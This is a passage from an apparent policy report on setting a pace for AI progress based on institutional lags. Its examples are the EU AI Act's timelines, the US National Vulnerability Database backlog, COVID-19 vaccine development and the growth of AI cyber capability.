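Slower progress lengthens regulators' lag if they learn mainly from seeing systems in use, but here it shortens the lag because fewer advances force them to redo work. Which effect is larger depends on how much rework each advance causes, and nobody seems to have measured this for the AI Act. One year of rework per change may be too high an estimate, since the legislators kept the risk-based structure of 2021 and added a chapter to it, so most of the earlier work survived. Laws that regulate uses rather than particular techniques should need less rework, although new technology can also make a system's use harder to define, as general-purpose models did.

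Companies can face the same problem with their own products. Under the Omnibus, a company that has put a high-risk system on the market before the duties start can keep selling it without meeting them until it significantly changes the design, which triggers the full requirements, including an assessment. A company that redesigns its system every six months would have trouble with an assessment that takes nine months. The exemption also gives companies a reason to leave old systems unchanged, and the postponement gave them 16 more months, or 12 for regulated products, to put exempt systems on the market.

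### Rules that skip steps

The high-risk duties take so long to apply partly because they need standards, authorities and assessment bodies. Other parts of the Act need fewer of these and took effect sooner. The first bans applied from 2 February 2025, less than four years after the proposal and almost three years before the first high-risk duties.

The chapter on general-purpose models was a late addition, yet it has applied since 2 August 2025, two years and eight months after the release of ChatGPT. Providers of these models can rely on the code of practice instead of waiting for standards, but following the code doesn't give them the legal presumption that they comply. The Commission's power to fine them also started only a year after the chapter began to apply, according to Legal 500.

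The new bans on intimate images and child sexual abuse material apply from 2 December 2026, just over a year after the Commission proposed the Omnibus. But DeepNude, an early app that created fake nude images of women, appeared in 2019, more than seven years before the bans apply, and most of that time passed before the proposal. A lag measured from the proposal leaves out the time legislators need to notice a problem and decide to act on it.

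## The backlog at the US National Vulnerability Database

The AI Act's deadlines show how long each step took, but not how much work an institution can do in a year. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a public catalogue of security flaws in software and hardware, offers a way to measure this because there are figures for both the flaws it receives and those its analysts finish processing. Since early 2024, it has received more flaws than its analysts could process.

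### What the database does

When someone reports a new flaw, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program gives it an identifier and publishes a short record. The NVD, part of the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), copies the record within about an hour. Its analysts then "enrich" the record by rating the flaw's severity, classifying its cause, adding references and listing the affected products in a machine-readable format, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026). Security teams rely on this information to find out whether they run the affected software and what to fix first.

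Analysts spend about 80% of their time on the severity rating and the product list. The product list takes longer because analysts often have to add new products and versions to NIST's dictionary by hand.

### How the backlog grew

Before 2024, the analysts generally kept up. They worked for a single contractor. Its contract lapsed in February 2024, and processing virtually stopped. NIST hired a replacement in May, but the new team was not fully trained until November. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had also stopped funding the database. A year earlier it had paid nearly $3.8 million, about half of the total.

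NIST's *NVD News* (2024) announced "temporary delays" in February and a growing backlog in April. In May, NIST expected to clear the backlog by the end of September. The Inspector General calculated that meeting that date would have required analysts to process about 6,200 flaws a month. Even a fully trained team with no other duties could have managed only about 5,300, and by the end of 2025 the actual team had never exceeded 5,000. In November 2024, NIST admitted that its estimate had been optimistic. By March 2025, it reported that submissions had grown by 32% in 2024 and that its earlier processing rate was no longer enough (Nextgov/FCW's *NIST’s vulnerability database logjam is still growing despite attempts to clear it* (2025)).

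| Year | New flaws | Flaws analysed | Backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 28,961 | Nearly all | Small |
| 2024 | About 40,000 | About 20,000 (estimate) | 13,000 in June, over 20,000 in November |
| 2025 | 48,185 | Nearly 42,000 | Over 27,000 in December |
| 2026 | About 100,000 by mid-November | | About 29,000 set aside in April |

The counts of new flaws come from Cisco Talos for 2023, from Trend Micro (2026) for 2024 and 2025, and from Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, for 2026. Counts vary by a few per cent between trackers. The backlog for November 2024 comes from Gooding (2024), in *NVD Backlog Tops 20,000 CVEs Awaiting Analysis as NIST Prepares System Updates*. The estimate of 20,000 analyses in 2024 is the number of new flaws minus the growth in the backlog.

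NIST (2026) says that its analysts processed 45% more flaws in 2025 than in any earlier year. The backlog still grew, because NIST received reports of about 6,000 more flaws than the analysts could handle.

### The decision to analyse only priority flaws

On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped trying to analyse every flaw. Each one still gets an entry, but analysts now concentrate on those that could do the most widespread damage, such as flaws in critical software. The rest are "lowest priority", though users can email NIST to request analysis of a particular one. NIST also stopped routinely calculating its own severity score when the organisation that reported the flaw has already supplied one.

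NIST moved backlogged flaws from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled", which contained about 29,000 entries, according to NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026). This removed the flaws from the queue without giving users any of the missing information.

Intake then rose further, to nearly 17,500 new flaws in October 2026, about four times as many as a year earlier (IBTimes Australia's *'Patchpocalypse'* (2026)). The Inspector General thought the 2024 team could analyse 5,300 a month, a rate that would have left more than 12,000 of October's flaws unanalysed. In August, Poireault's *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (2026) reported that NIST had asked the public how to modernise the database for AI-powered research.

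### How many of the flaws AI found

The backlog started because the contract lapsed and processing stopped, not because of AI. In their reply to the Inspector General, NIST's lawyers complained that the evaluation ignored the spread of AI at the time of the lapse, but some of the rise in submissions had an administrative cause. In February 2024, the Linux project gained the right to issue its own CVE identifiers and began assigning them to thousands of bug fixes (Epoch AI, 2026).

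AI is a more plausible explanation for the surge in 2026. Epoch AI's data contain a large jump that coincides with Anthropic's 7 April announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws on its own. In June, the security association FIRST expected about 66,000 new flaws for the whole year (Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026)), but the total passed that figure by mid-September.

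From 2023 to 2025, the number of new flaws grew by about 29% a year. At that rate, about 54,000 would have appeared in 2026 by mid-November. The actual number was close to 100,000, so by this rough estimate, the surge accounts for about 45% of the year's flaws.

AI did not necessarily find all of these. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) points out that organisations that issue CVE identifiers have been clearing their own backlogs, and that GitHub and the security company VulnCheck have added old records. But AI may already have contributed to the earlier trend.

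Josh Bressers of VulnCheck believes that AI is behind "a majority" of what the company is seeing. Yet VulnCheck attributes 442 of the year's flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5%, and counted 1,061 credited to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of 2026, roughly 3% of the total. Google's threat researchers think such counts are far too low, partly because CVE records have no standard way to record that AI found a flaw (ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026)). AI therefore probably caused a large part of the increase since April, but the evidence for any particular share is weak.

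AI also adds reports of flaws that don't exist. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) describes 55 CVE entries that came from a single GitHub repository. The security company JFrog found that AI had invented 54 of them, but they still reached the NVD. Discovering that such a report is false may take a person much longer than the seconds an AI model can take to write it.

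### Three paths for the backlog

The NVD's backlog follows a simple rule:

change in backlog = inflow − processing

The same rule applies to any adaptation deficit, a term the geographer Ian Burton introduced in 2004 to describe societies poorly adapted even to their current climate. These societies suffer avoidable losses from floods and storms, and would keep suffering them even if the climate stopped changing.

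Suppose that the NVD starts with its backlog of 27,000 at the end of 2025, and consider three possible paths:

- **Constant inflow above capacity.** Each year 48,000 flaws arrive and analysts process 42,000.
- **Exponential inflow, linear capacity.** The inflow grows by 29% a year from 48,000. Capacity grows by 13,000 a year from 42,000, which is about how far the 2025 figure exceeded the previous record.
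- **Inflow equal to capacity.** Each year 42,000 flaws arrive and analysts process all 42,000.

| End of year | Constant inflow | Exponential inflow | Inflow equal to capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 27,000 | 27,000 | 27,000 |
| 2026 | 33,000 | 34,000 | 27,000 |
| 2027 | 39,000 | 46,000 | 27,000 |
| 2028 | 45,000 | 68,000 | 27,000 |
| 2029 | 51,000 | 107,000 | 27,000 |
| 2030 | 57,000 | 171,000 | 27,000 |

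On the first path, the backlog grows by 6,000 a year. If analysts work through flaws in order of arrival, a new one has to wait for

backlog ÷ yearly processing

The lag is about eight months at the end of 2025 and 16 months at the end of 2030. It doubles even though analysts need no more time for each flaw. A historian who measured the lag in 2025 and treated it as a fixed property of the institution would underestimate later lags.

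The second path is almost the same as the first for a year, then quickly becomes much worse. Faster hiring may only postpone the problem. If capacity grew by 26,000 a year instead of 13,000, analysts would clear the backlog in 2028, but a new one would begin to form in 2031. In between, NIST could easily believe it had solved the problem. Actual inflow in 2026 was already far above the 62,000 that the second path assumes.

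On the third path, the backlog stops growing but never shrinks. A new flaw still waits about eight months in 2030, as it did in 2025.

### The holding pace and the recovery pace

The holding pace is the fastest inflow that keeps a backlog from growing, and it equals the institution's throughput. To clear the backlog, the inflow has to be lower than that. If P is the throughput, D the backlog and T the number of years allowed for clearing it, the recovery pace is

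P − D/T

To clear its backlog of 27,000 flaws in five years, the NVD could receive no more than 42,000 − 27,000/5 = 36,600 new ones a year, 13% below the 42,000 that would keep the backlog steady. To clear it in two years, the NVD could receive no more than 28,500 a year.

NIST can't control how many flaws people find, but a pacing rule for AI would control the inflow. Suppose institutions can absorb 5 points of AI progress a year and already trail by 30 points, when the tolerable gap G is 15. Holding progress to 5 points a year would leave them 30 points behind indefinitely. They don't have to catch up completely, only to within the tolerable gap, so the recovery pace is

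P − (D − G)/T

For recovery within five years, this gives 5 − (30 − 15)/5 = 2 points a year. After that, progress could return to 5 points a year.

Pausing first would be better in this example. If AI gained nothing for three years and then 5 points a year for two, it would gain 10 points over the five years, the same as at a steady 2 points a year. But the gap would shrink to 15 points in three years instead of five. This assumes that institutions catch up as quickly during a pause, which they may not do if they learn mainly from seeing new systems in use.

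### Unequal, expired and duplicated work

The model counts every flaw equally, although attackers use very few of them. VulnCheck knows of 1,363 exploited flaws in 2026, out of about 100,000 (Channel NewsAsia's *Patching in the AI age may underlie some of the major tech* (2026)). Google's researchers put the exploited share at 0.23%, about a sixth of VulnCheck's figure. At their 2025 speed, the NVD's analysts could process all 1,363 in about 12 days. A backlog of 27,000 unexploited flaws may do less harm than a week's delay in processing one that attackers are using.

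That is a good argument for NIST's decision to set priorities, but NIST has sometimes been slow to analyse even flaws that are known to be exploited. NIST says that the backlog it set aside contained no flaws from CISA's catalogue of such flaws. The Inspector General examined 226 flaws that joined this catalogue between February 2024 and December 2025 before NIST had analysed them. For 34% of them, analysts took longer than one weekday, which the Inspector General considered a reasonable limit. It is also hard to predict which flaws attackers will use, and the missing analysis would help.

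Some old flaws stop mattering because people replace the affected software. If a fifth of the waiting flaws lapse in this way each year, the backlog on the first path levels off at 6,000 ÷ 0.2 = 30,000, where the number that lapse each year equals the excess inflow. If inflow equals capacity, the backlog shrinks to about 9,000 within five years, so the holding pace also slowly reduces the past lag. If inflow grew exponentially, the backlog would still eventually grow without limit.

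However, a flaw can also become old because attackers have already exploited it. According to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026), the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. If flaws wait eight months for analysis, attackers will have exploited most of the ones they want before analysts look at them.

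The backlog overstates how much information users lack about severity, because other organisations also do some of the work. By August 2025, nearly 80% of the CVE Program's participants supplied severity scores with the flaws they reported, and CISA started its own analysis programme in May 2024. But CISA stopped listing affected products in December 2024, partly because the work took so long, and the NVD is now the only federal source of these lists.

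### Capacity can respond

The model treats capacity as independent of the backlog, whereas in the simple model at the start of the report an institution works faster the further it falls behind. The NVD did speed up, from about 29,000 flaws a year before the lapse to 13,000 more than that in 2025, when the backlog averaged about 24,000. If each waiting flaw always prompted the same extra effort, the backlog would stabilize at about 35,000 with an inflow of 48,000 a year, and at about 131,000 with an inflow of 100,000. TheSECOND case would require analysts to process 100,000 flaws a year, far more than the roughly 64,000 implied by the Inspector General's estimate of 5,300 a month. Working faster as the backlog grows can therefore be enough at one pace but not at a higher one, although one year of data can't establish such a relationship, and some of the increase may have had other causes.

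The response was also slow. CISA began to publish its own analyses in May 2024, but NIST didn't make full use of them until March 2025. NIST's system couldn't show who had supplied which information, and NIST didn't want CISA's work to look like its own. Meanwhile, the two agencies duplicated at least 21,000 pieces of analysis. The Inspector General concluded that even if the backlog were cleared immediately, a new one would soon form unless NIST changed its strategy.

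Part of the extra capacity may come from doing less work on each flaw, which matters only to the extent that the abandoned work was useful. The Inspector General had specialists independently score 69 flaws twice, and the two ratings matched exactly for only 12%. NIST objected that its own analysts have months of training and double-check each score. If the ratings are as inconsistent as the test suggests, NIST loses little by accepting other organisations' scores, but if its own analysts are more reliable, part of the higher throughput comes from a lower standard.

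More funding may be the easiest way to increase the NVD's capacity. CISA's lost contribution was less than $4 million a year, and NIST replaced only part of it with one-off funds. Extra staff can't keep up with exponential growth forever, but at this price it would make little sense to slow AI development to match the NVD's throughput without first trying to raise it. A target rate should depend on what institutions could process with adequate funding, which may be much more than they process now.

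## COVID-19 vaccines and whether past delays predict future ones

A few million dollars more might have let the NVD's analysts keep up, so their past speed partly reflects their budget. Similarly, if an institution took ten years to adapt, the delay may reflect low priority, and the institution might adapt much faster under pressure. Vaccine development is a good test because it had a well-documented lag of about a decade, which developers beat by a wide margin in 2020.

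### From a decade to eleven months

*Risk in Vaccine Research and Development Quantified* (Pronker, Weenen and colleagues, 2013) covers 605 vaccine candidates in development between 1998 and 2009. The average vaccine took 10.7 years to go from laboratory and animal tests to the market, and only 6% of candidates reached the market.

| Stage | What happens | Average duration (years) |
|---|---|---|
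| Preclinical | Tests in the laboratory and on animals | 1.5 |
| Phase 1 trial | Safety in a small group, usually under 100 people | 2.5 |
| Phase 2 trial | Common side effects and first signs of effectiveness, in up to hundreds of people | 2.9 |
| Phase 3 trial | Safety and effectiveness in up to thousands of people | 2.6 |
| Review | A regulator decides whether to license the vaccine | 1.2 |

The descriptions of the trials are based on *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

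The ten-year lag looked stable. Projects from 1983 to 1994 had also taken about a decade, so if anything the lag had grown slightly. *A Review of the Progress and Challenges of Developing a Vaccine* reports that the fastest vaccine on record, against mumps, had taken about five years.

Scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 12 January 2020. The next day, researchers at Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on the design of their vaccine. The first volunteer received it 63 days later (*The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*). Americans outside the trials got their first shots on 14 December. By the end of the year, at least ten vaccines had some form of authorisation somewhere in the world (*How manufacturing won or lost the COVID-19 vaccine race*).

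Eleven months is about a twelfth of the usual time. The comparison is slightly unfair because the first US vaccines had only an emergency authorisation and still needed a full licence, but the missing licence accounts for only a small part of the difference.

### Where the time went

Developers normally run trial phases in sequence, waiting for the results of one before they pay for the next, larger one. This is sensible when most candidates fail, but it takes longer than overlapping the phases. GAO found that during the pandemic, companies combined trial phases or ran them concurrently, and did some animal studies at the same time as human trials. They still collected initial safety data from a small group before they began the large trials.

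Most stages must have become much faster, because overlap alone can't explain the result. If a developer ran all three trial phases at the same time, with each taking as long as usual, the trials would take 2.9 years instead of 8 and the whole process 5.6 years. Even if all five stages started on the same day, the process would still take 2.9 years, the length of the slowest stage.

Money helped mainly by removing reasons to wait. Companies began large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccines worked, and in some cases the government bore the financial risk. The government also promised to buy vaccines that did not exist yet, agreeing, for instance, to pay Pfizer $2 billion for 100 million doses once it had a working vaccine (*Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation*). According to *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines*, the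 US government spent at least $31.9 billion on vaccines that use mRNA, a molecule that instructs cells to make a protein. Of the money spent after the pandemic started, 92% went on buying doses and 7% on clinical trials.

High infection rates also shortened the trials. In a typical phase 3 trial, some participants get a placebo, and researchers wait until enough people have fallen ill to compare the groups. Suppose they need 150 cases and have given 20,000 people a placebo. If 1% of these people fall ill each month, the placebo group alone reaches 150 cases in about three weeks, compared with seven and a half months if only 0.1% do. This advantage came from the same outbreak that made the vaccine urgent, and more funding could not have produced it.

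Finally, much of the work was done before the pandemic. Earlier research on the related diseases SARS and MERS had helped identify the spike protein on the virus's surface as the part to target. French scientists had made the first mRNA vaccines in 1993, as *How Did We Get Here* notes, so the lag measured from then was 27 years. Before the pandemic, the US government had invested $337 million in research behind the mRNA vaccines, about 1% of what it eventually invested. Similarly, Lurie, Saville and colleagues (2020), in *Developing Covid-19 Vaccines at Pandemic Speed*, attribute the relatively quick vaccine in the 2009 influenza pandemic largely to influenza-vaccine technology that was already well developed.

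Anyone using the eleven months as evidence about other institutions therefore has to ask whether those institutions have done comparable groundwork. An agency writing its first rule on AI agents without staff who understand them is in a position more like that of vaccine researchers in 1993 than in 2020.

### What stayed slow

Regulators authorised the first two US vaccines after researchers had monitored participants for about two months. More money could have paid for more participants, but researchers still could not have known how anyone would fare after two years. Large trials also miss rare side effects. If a side effect affects one person in 100,000, there is an 82% chance that no cases will occur among 20,000 people vaccinated in a trial. Regulators linked rare blood clots to the AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson vaccines only in 2021, after millions of people had received them.

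Production also fell behind its targets. By the end of January 2021, companies had released 63.7 million doses in the US, about a third of what they owed by the end of March. The rush to produce vaccines even lengthened some lags. One manufacturing plant waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that normally arrived within a week, because producers worldwide wanted them at once.

Distribution was fast by historical standards but very uneven. By February 2021, Israel had given more than 78 doses per 100 people, while Pakistan, Bolivia and several other countries had given fewer than 0.1. Public distrust was another obstacle, reflected in the subtitle of *How Did We Get Here*, "The Best Vaccines Ever Facing the Highest Public Hesitancy?" According to GAO, typically 70 to 90% of people must be immune to limit the spread of a disease, so society had not finished adapting when the first vaccine was ready.

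### Lags with a fixed part

The formula r = G/τ needs a single value of τ. The institution from the beginning of the report has a lag of 5 years and a tolerable gap of 15 points, so its target rate is 3 points a year. If pressure halves the lag to 2.5 years, the rate doubles to 6. If the institution could cut its lag to a twelfth, as vaccine development did, the rate would be 36.

Each of these rates is correct for a particular level of effort, so choosing a rate also means deciding how hard institutions should have to work. A high rate depends on them sustaining that effort. If regulators allow 6 points a year because an institution has halved its lag, and the effort later lapses, the gap grows from 15 points towards 30.

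A better estimate separates the part of the lag that effort can shorten from the part that it can't. Let F be the fixed part, C the compressible part under ordinary conditions, and k the factor by which extra effort speeds up the compressible part. Then

τ = F + C/k

and the target rate is

r = G ÷ (F + C/k)

The rate can't exceed G/F, however large k becomes. This is the same relationship as Amdahl's law in computer science, which gives a program's maximum speedup when only part of it runs faster. The table shows the target rate for a total lag of 5 years and a tolerable gap of 15 points.

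| Fixed part of the 5 years | Ordinary effort | Compressible part twice as fast | Compressible part ten times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 6 | 30 | None |
| 1 year | 3 | 5 | 10.7 | 15 |
| 2 years | 3 | 4.3 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 years | 3 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 3.75 |

The four institutions would look identical in the historical record because each takes five years under ordinary effort, but their safe rates can differ by a factor of eight under pressure.

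A crash programme can reveal an upper limit on the fixed part of a delay. Developers finished the first COVID-19 vaccines in eleven months, so the fixed part can't have been longer than that, at least for this virus, with the knowledge available in January 2020 and the safety checks that regulators then accepted. Few of the institutions that must adapt to AI have faced a comparable test. Some of their fixed parts are easy to guess, such as the time a new employee needs to learn the job, but even that may depend on how much help the employee gets.

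Institutions also can't all speed up at once by taking resources from each other. By December 2020, the US government had given priority ratings to 18 supply contracts for vaccine companies, which put those companies ahead of their suppliers' other customers. Such ratings work only if most customers don't have one. *Developing Vaccines for SARS-CoV-2 and Future Epidemics and Pandemics* adds that companies responding to earlier outbreaks had to divert resources from their main business, often for many years. If AI required courts, regulators and security teams to hurry at the same time, they would compete for the same few experts. Estimates of k based on one institution hurrying alone would then be too high for all of them together.

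### Why short bursts look faster

Suppose an agency absorbs 6 points of AI progress in one year, then none for three years while its staff recover. Its rate is 6 points a year over the first year but only 1.5 over all four. A pacing rule meant to last for decades should use the lower figure.

Scientists who study slow change know this problem well. In 1983 the palaeontologist Philip Gingerich showed that evolution appears to run faster the shorter the interval over which researchers measure it. *Fluctuating selection* gives the relationship as

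R = a × tᶻ, with z close to −1

where R is the measured rate, t is the interval and a is a constant. A rate measured over an interval ten times as long is therefore about a tenth as high. In other words, the total amount of change is about the same however long researchers wait. One explanation, which *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* discusses for both biology and human culture, is that long intervals average over fast periods, slow periods and reversals.

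Kemp, Eichenseer and Kiessling (2015), in *Maximum rates of climate change are systematically underestimated in the geological record*, found a similar pattern in 194 past changes in temperature, mostly from the geological record. When the interval is ten times as long, the measured rate is about eight times lower. For example, the ocean surface warmed by about 10°C over roughly 60,000 years around the largest mass extinction, 252 million years ago. That average rate is 42 times slower than the warming of the past 50 years. But the ancient warming included pauses and reversals, and Kemp and colleagues think it probably exceeded today's rates for decades at a time. This is also a problem for warming limits based on how vegetation coped after the last ice age, since plants may have survived bursts of warming faster than the average rate.

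Part of the pattern may be a statistical artefact. O’Meara and Beaulieu (2024), in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates*, point out that every measured rate contains an error divided by time:

measured rate = true change/time + error/time

An error of 2 points in an AI capability score adds 4 points a year to a rate measured over six months, but only 0.2 to one measured over ten years. To test how much this effect matters in studies of evolution, O'Meara and Beaulieu randomly shuffled the amounts of change in existing datasets among the time intervals. In the largest dataset, with 5,886 observations, a model fitted to the real data explained 86.9% of the variation in rates. Models fitted to shuffled data explained 85.6% on average, so nearly all of the apparent pattern could arise even if the amount of evolution were unrelated to time.

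To guard against this, Kemp and colleagues compared the interval with the amount of warming or cooling as well as with its rate. The amount grows only slightly with the interval, so most of the eightfold drop in the rate comes from dividing by a longer time. Whether the cause is noise or real bursts of change, a rate from an eleven-month emergency is not comparable with one from a century of ordinary lawmaking. A regulator would have to measure both institutions and AI over intervals about as long as the pacing rule is meant to last.

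### When the rule changes the lag

Past institutional lags occurred without a rule pacing AI capability growth, and such a rule could change them. The economist Robert Lucas described the general problem in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). He argued that people base their decisions on the policies they expect, so a change of policy also changes the statistical relationships that economists observed under the old one.

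His best-known example concerns inflation. Economists had noticed that output tended to be higher when inflation was high, and some concluded that permanently higher inflation would buy permanently higher output. In Lucas's model, businesses produce more only when prices rise faster than they expected, because they partly mistake general inflation for higher demand for their own goods:

extra output = b × (inflation − expected inflation)

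Suppose b is 0.5 and inflation has averaged 2% for years. In a year with 4% inflation, output is 1% above its trend, and the data show a reliable trade-off. If the government then aims for 4% every year, businesses come to expect it and the extra output disappears. The trade-off was real, but it depended on the government not trying to exploit it.

A lag could fail in the same way. Suppose an agency needs five years to adapt because each new AI model brings complaints, bad press and hearings. The regulator uses this lag to set a rate of 3 points a year. The slower pace makes the agency's work less urgent, and it takes seven and a half years to adapt. The regulator then lowers the rate to 2 points, which relieves the pressure further. The rule can also shorten the lag, since AI companies would gain from a shorter one and might pay for training or lend the agency their experts. Existing records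 can't show which effect would be stronger, because no agency's lag has ever determined how fast AI companies may proceed.

Lucas left open the possibility of predicting a policy's effects. He thought that economists should study how behaviour varies with policy, and that people respond more predictably to rules they know and understand than to a series of unexplained decisions. For pacing AI, this favours a schedule announced years in advance over a rate that officials recalculate whenever an institution reports a new lag. A fixed schedule also prevents an agency from slowing AI down by working slowly.

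This criticism applies less to the fixed part of a lag, since two months of safety monitoring take two months under any policy, than to the compressible part, which depends on people's incentives. Even in economics, how much the problem matters in practice is an empirical question. Some Keynesians tested for such shifts in behaviour and concluded that the inflation and unemployment of the 1970s had other causes.

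### Emergencies without a fast response

Even for vaccines, researchers disagree about whether ordinary lags are mostly due to low priority. *Development of a TB vaccine trial site in Africa* describes the usual figures as based on "limited government and industry involvement and a minimal global effort". But Pronker and colleagues found that vaccines were no more likely to succeed when the disease burden was higher or more money was invested. HIV attracted substantial resources, yet the HIV projects in their data needed 17 years for the stages up to phase 3, and none produced an approved vaccine. The main obstacle was probably HIV itself, but a government that looked only at the COVID-19 programme might blame a lack of effort.

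The institutions in the earlier sections also faced pressure but didn't adapt quickly. European standards bodies missed two successive deadlines, and the NVD's backlog kept growing for more than a year after it had become a public embarrassment. These cases suggest that urgency alone isn't enough to make institutions adapt quickly. They don't prove that a crash programme would have failed, because neither case was an emergency on the scale of a pandemic and neither institution received billions of dollars.

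Companies facing the same emergency also got different results. Okuyama (2022), in *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems*, compared BioNTech and Moderna with a Japanese company that tried to develop an mRNA vaccine and did not succeed quickly. BioNTech and Moderna had spent years on the technology and had already tested it in people against other diseases. A comparison of three companies is not conclusive, but it supports the view that earlier work determined how much companies could achieve under pressure.

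Haste can also lower quality. In 1976, the US government feared an influenza pandemic and vaccinated about 45 million people within a few months. The pandemic never came, and the vaccine caused roughly one extra case of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, per 100,000 people. An ordinary trial would have been too small to detect this, so the mistake was more in vaccinating so many people before the disease had begun to spread than in the testing. The COVID-19 vaccines turned out better. *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines* points out that they went through the same steps as other vaccines, and both of the first US vaccines were about 95% effective in trials. An institution that saves time by skipping steps, as the European standards bodies did when they let drafts bypass the final vote, can't assume the same result.

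Both the usual lag in vaccine development and the COVID-19 record come from selected cases. Pronker and colleagues left abandoned projects out of their average durations, so the 10.7-year figure covers only projects that continued, and the wait for a disease without a vaccine can be much longer. People remember the COVID-19 vaccines because they were the fastest of the successes.

One vaccine developer could also fail without stopping the whole effort, because others were working on the same problem. At the usual 6% chance of success, a government would need to back 49 independent candidates for a 95% chance that at least one works. The odds were evidently much better for COVID-19, since regulators had authorised two of the six candidates in the US programme by January 2021. But a country has only one national legislature and usually one regulator for a given field, so it can't run several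 in parallel and use whichever finishes first. Unless such an institution has already done most of the preparation, its ordinary lag is a safer basis for a target rate than the speed of the vaccine programme.

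## Cyber defence and the question of which institution sets the limit

To base a target rate on ordinary lags, we still have to choose which institution's lag to use. In the earlier example, network defenders set the limit, even though courts were much slower, because defenders could not safely fall as far behind AI as courts could. That example assumed the same rate of AI progress for both, but AI improves faster in some fields than in others, and in few as fast as in hacking.

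### Calculating the load on an institution

An institution's load combines its lag, its tolerable gap and the speed of AI progress in its own domain:

load = (capability growth in its domain × lag) ÷ tolerable gap

The part in brackets is the gap the institution ends up with under steady growth. A load of 1 means that this gap equals the largest one people will tolerate, and a load of 2 means that it is twice that size. If growth speeds up by the same proportion in every domain, the institution with the highest load is the binding constraint.

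Consider two institutions, with invented numbers:

| | Software patching | School curricula |
|---|---|---|
| Capability growth in the domain (points a year) | 30 | 10 |
| Lag (years) | 0.5 | 5 |
| Tolerable gap (points) | 5 | 70 |
| Load | 3 | 0.71 |
| Fastest tolerable growth (points a year) | 10 | 14 |

Schools take ten times as long to adapt as patching does, but they are still below their limit, while patching is at three times its own. This is partly because cyber capability is growing faster and partly because schools can tolerate a larger gap. Pupils with a syllabus five years out of date still learn most of what they need, but an attacker may need only one unpatched server to get into a whole network.

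Both tolerable gaps are judgements, so the ranking could be wrong. But schools would become the binding constraint only if people tolerated a patching gap of more than 21 points, over four times the assumed value.

The load also shows where faster adaptation would help. In this example, speeding up curriculum reform wouldn't allow AI to progress any faster. Cutting the patching lag from six months to two would reduce the patching load to 1, and neither institution would then require a slowdown.

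### How fast cyber capability grows

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures cyber capability by time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, based on how long a human expert would need. AISI estimates that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

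In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months, or 2.8-fold growth a year. By February 2026, the estimate was 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, but leaves open whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

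If we measure growth and the tolerable gap in doublings, shortening the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 raises the load on defenders by 70%, even if they patch as fast as before. A regulator who had set a limit in November would have needed to revise it within three months.

The estimates are uncertain because they rest on few models and few long tasks. The February figure stays between 4.1 and 5 months when any single model is left out, but only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Experts guessed the durations of nearly two thirds of the tasks. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved almost all of the longest tasks, so the test can no longer measure the limits of their abilities. AISI had also limited how much text the models could process per task, to keep results comparable over time. Without this limit, it could not have calculated a horizon.

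AISI also runs cyber ranges, simulated company networks where a model must carry out a long attack from start to finish. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both ranges, succeeding in 6 of 10 attempts on one and 3 of 10 on the other. An earlier version of the same model had not completed both, so a pacing rule that counts only new releases would miss some progress. But the ranges have no active defenders, and success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected network.

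Some experts think that Anthropic has exaggerated what Mythos Preview can do. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier rejects the claim that it finds flaws better than other models. Epoch AI reports another common argument, that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch caused no catastrophe. That is some evidence that defenders can tolerate a larger gap than many feared. But if other models are just as capable, defenders have more to worry about, because more people have access to the same skills.

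### How long patching takes

A software flaw remains dangerous until someone has confirmed it, the developers have written a patch, and the people who run the software have installed it. Project Glasswing, which gave defenders first access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026, provides some evidence on the first two steps. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page names Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

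Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on 22 May, reports that the project's partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their software within about a month. Anthropic itself scanned over 1,000 open-source projects. By then it had reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Across all severities, maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 flaws, according to Anthropic dashboard figures quoted in Openwall (2026).

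Anthropic puts the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. If this average covers only the flaws that maintainers had already fixed, it understates the lag, because 86% were still open and some of those will take months. Anthropic expected many more patches soon, since most maintainers were still early in the 90 days they customarily get before a flaw becomes public. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly to give them more time to design patches.

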